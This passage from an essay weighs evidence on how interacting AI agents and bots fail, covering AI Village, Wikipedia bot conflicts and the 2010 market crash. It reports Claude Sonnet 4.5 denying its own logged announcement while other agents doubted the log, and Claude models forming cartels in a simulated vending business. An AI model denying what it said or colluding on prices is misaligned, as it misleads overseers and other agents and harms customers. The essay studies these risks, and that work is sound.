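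A group of agents can go wrong even when its members can do the task. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game in AI Village in which agents secretly rolled a die each day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the shared code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it had rolled a one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped chat log, but Sonnet kept denying the announcement. Other agents began to doubt the log, and the one that had first noticed the message apologised for spreading unverified information.

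Any of these agents could probably have found a message in a log if tested on that alone. They failed because of how they weighed each other's confidence. Kozobarich thinks better models won't automatically fix such problems. But AI Village is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from the group and how much from one stubborn agent.

Some properties of programs tested separately still hold when the programs interact. If a program never sets a price above $200, whatever input it receives, it will not do so with any partner. Likewise, if two agents each have a fixed budget of $20 a day, they cannot together spend more than $40. But properties of a joint result, such as whether a market price is sensible or whether an attack is completed, depend on all the participants.

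Developers do little testing of what happens when agents interact. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the only multi-agent tests in developers' published safety reports were a few basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and the simulated vending business in which Claude models had formed cartels.

### The case against alarm

The well-known cases got attention because they are strange. People don't write about two repricers that settle at an ordinary price like $14.99. If a million pairs of programs interact every day and one pair does something absurd, that pair will be in the news, and a reader who hears ten such stories learns almost nothing about the others.

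Most of the harm was also small or soon undone. Nobody bought the textbook at $23.7 million, readers could not see the changes Mathbot and FrescoBot made, and in May 2010 share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

Genuine fights were also rare among Wikipedia's bots, the best-measured population. Geiger and Halfaker's combined figures put them at somewhere between one in 20,000 and one in 40,000 bot edits to articles, or perhaps one in 2,500 if their upper limit is right. Geiger and Halfaker also noted that almost a decade of earlier research on how Wikipedia governs its bots had not mentioned conflict on the scale that the first study reported.

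This objection is a strong reason not to treat the famous cases as proof that runaway interactions are common, but a weaker reason to ignore them. Selection also hides cases, since prices that settle too high, or bots that undo each other's work unnoticed, will never become a story.

Rare failures can also be expensive on average. If 99,999 interactions out of 100,000 cost nothing and one costs $100 million, the average cost is $1,000 per interaction. The evidence from markets roughly fits this pattern, since Yueshen's estimate of what the 2010 crash cost the fund alone started at $98.6 million. By contrast, the worst recorded loops in an online encyclopedia removed some references for a few days.

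Most of the mild cases stayed mild because the loops were slow enough for somebody to react. Wikipedia's loops took days, weeks or months to do noticeable damage. In the last 14 seconds before the E-mini pause, nobody could have understood what was happening, let alone telephoned another firm. The pause worked because the exchange had built it beforehand. Where no such limit exists, past slow loops are a poor guide to how much damage a fast one could do.

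The low rate on Wikipedia also comes from an unusually well-supervised site, with bodies such as the Bot Approvals Group. Addbot's owner got permission from many language editions, and a separate global approval for those too small to have their own approval process. An agent on the open internet doesn't need anyone's permission, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures between different organisations' agents may be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

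That doesn't show that such agents will fight more often. They can negotiate a truce, as the Mythos 5 agents usually did in Anthropic's experiment. But the small number of incidents so far is weak evidence of safety, because organisations still rarely connect their agents on purpose.

Severity and speed therefore seem good reasons to worry about markets and shared computer systems, but not about link formatting. It is harder to judge how much the lack of an approval body matters, because nobody has measured how often agents with different owners get into conflict. Geiger and Halfaker could count conflicts between Wikipedia's bots because every edit is public. Each company holds only its own agents' records, which cover one side of an exchange.
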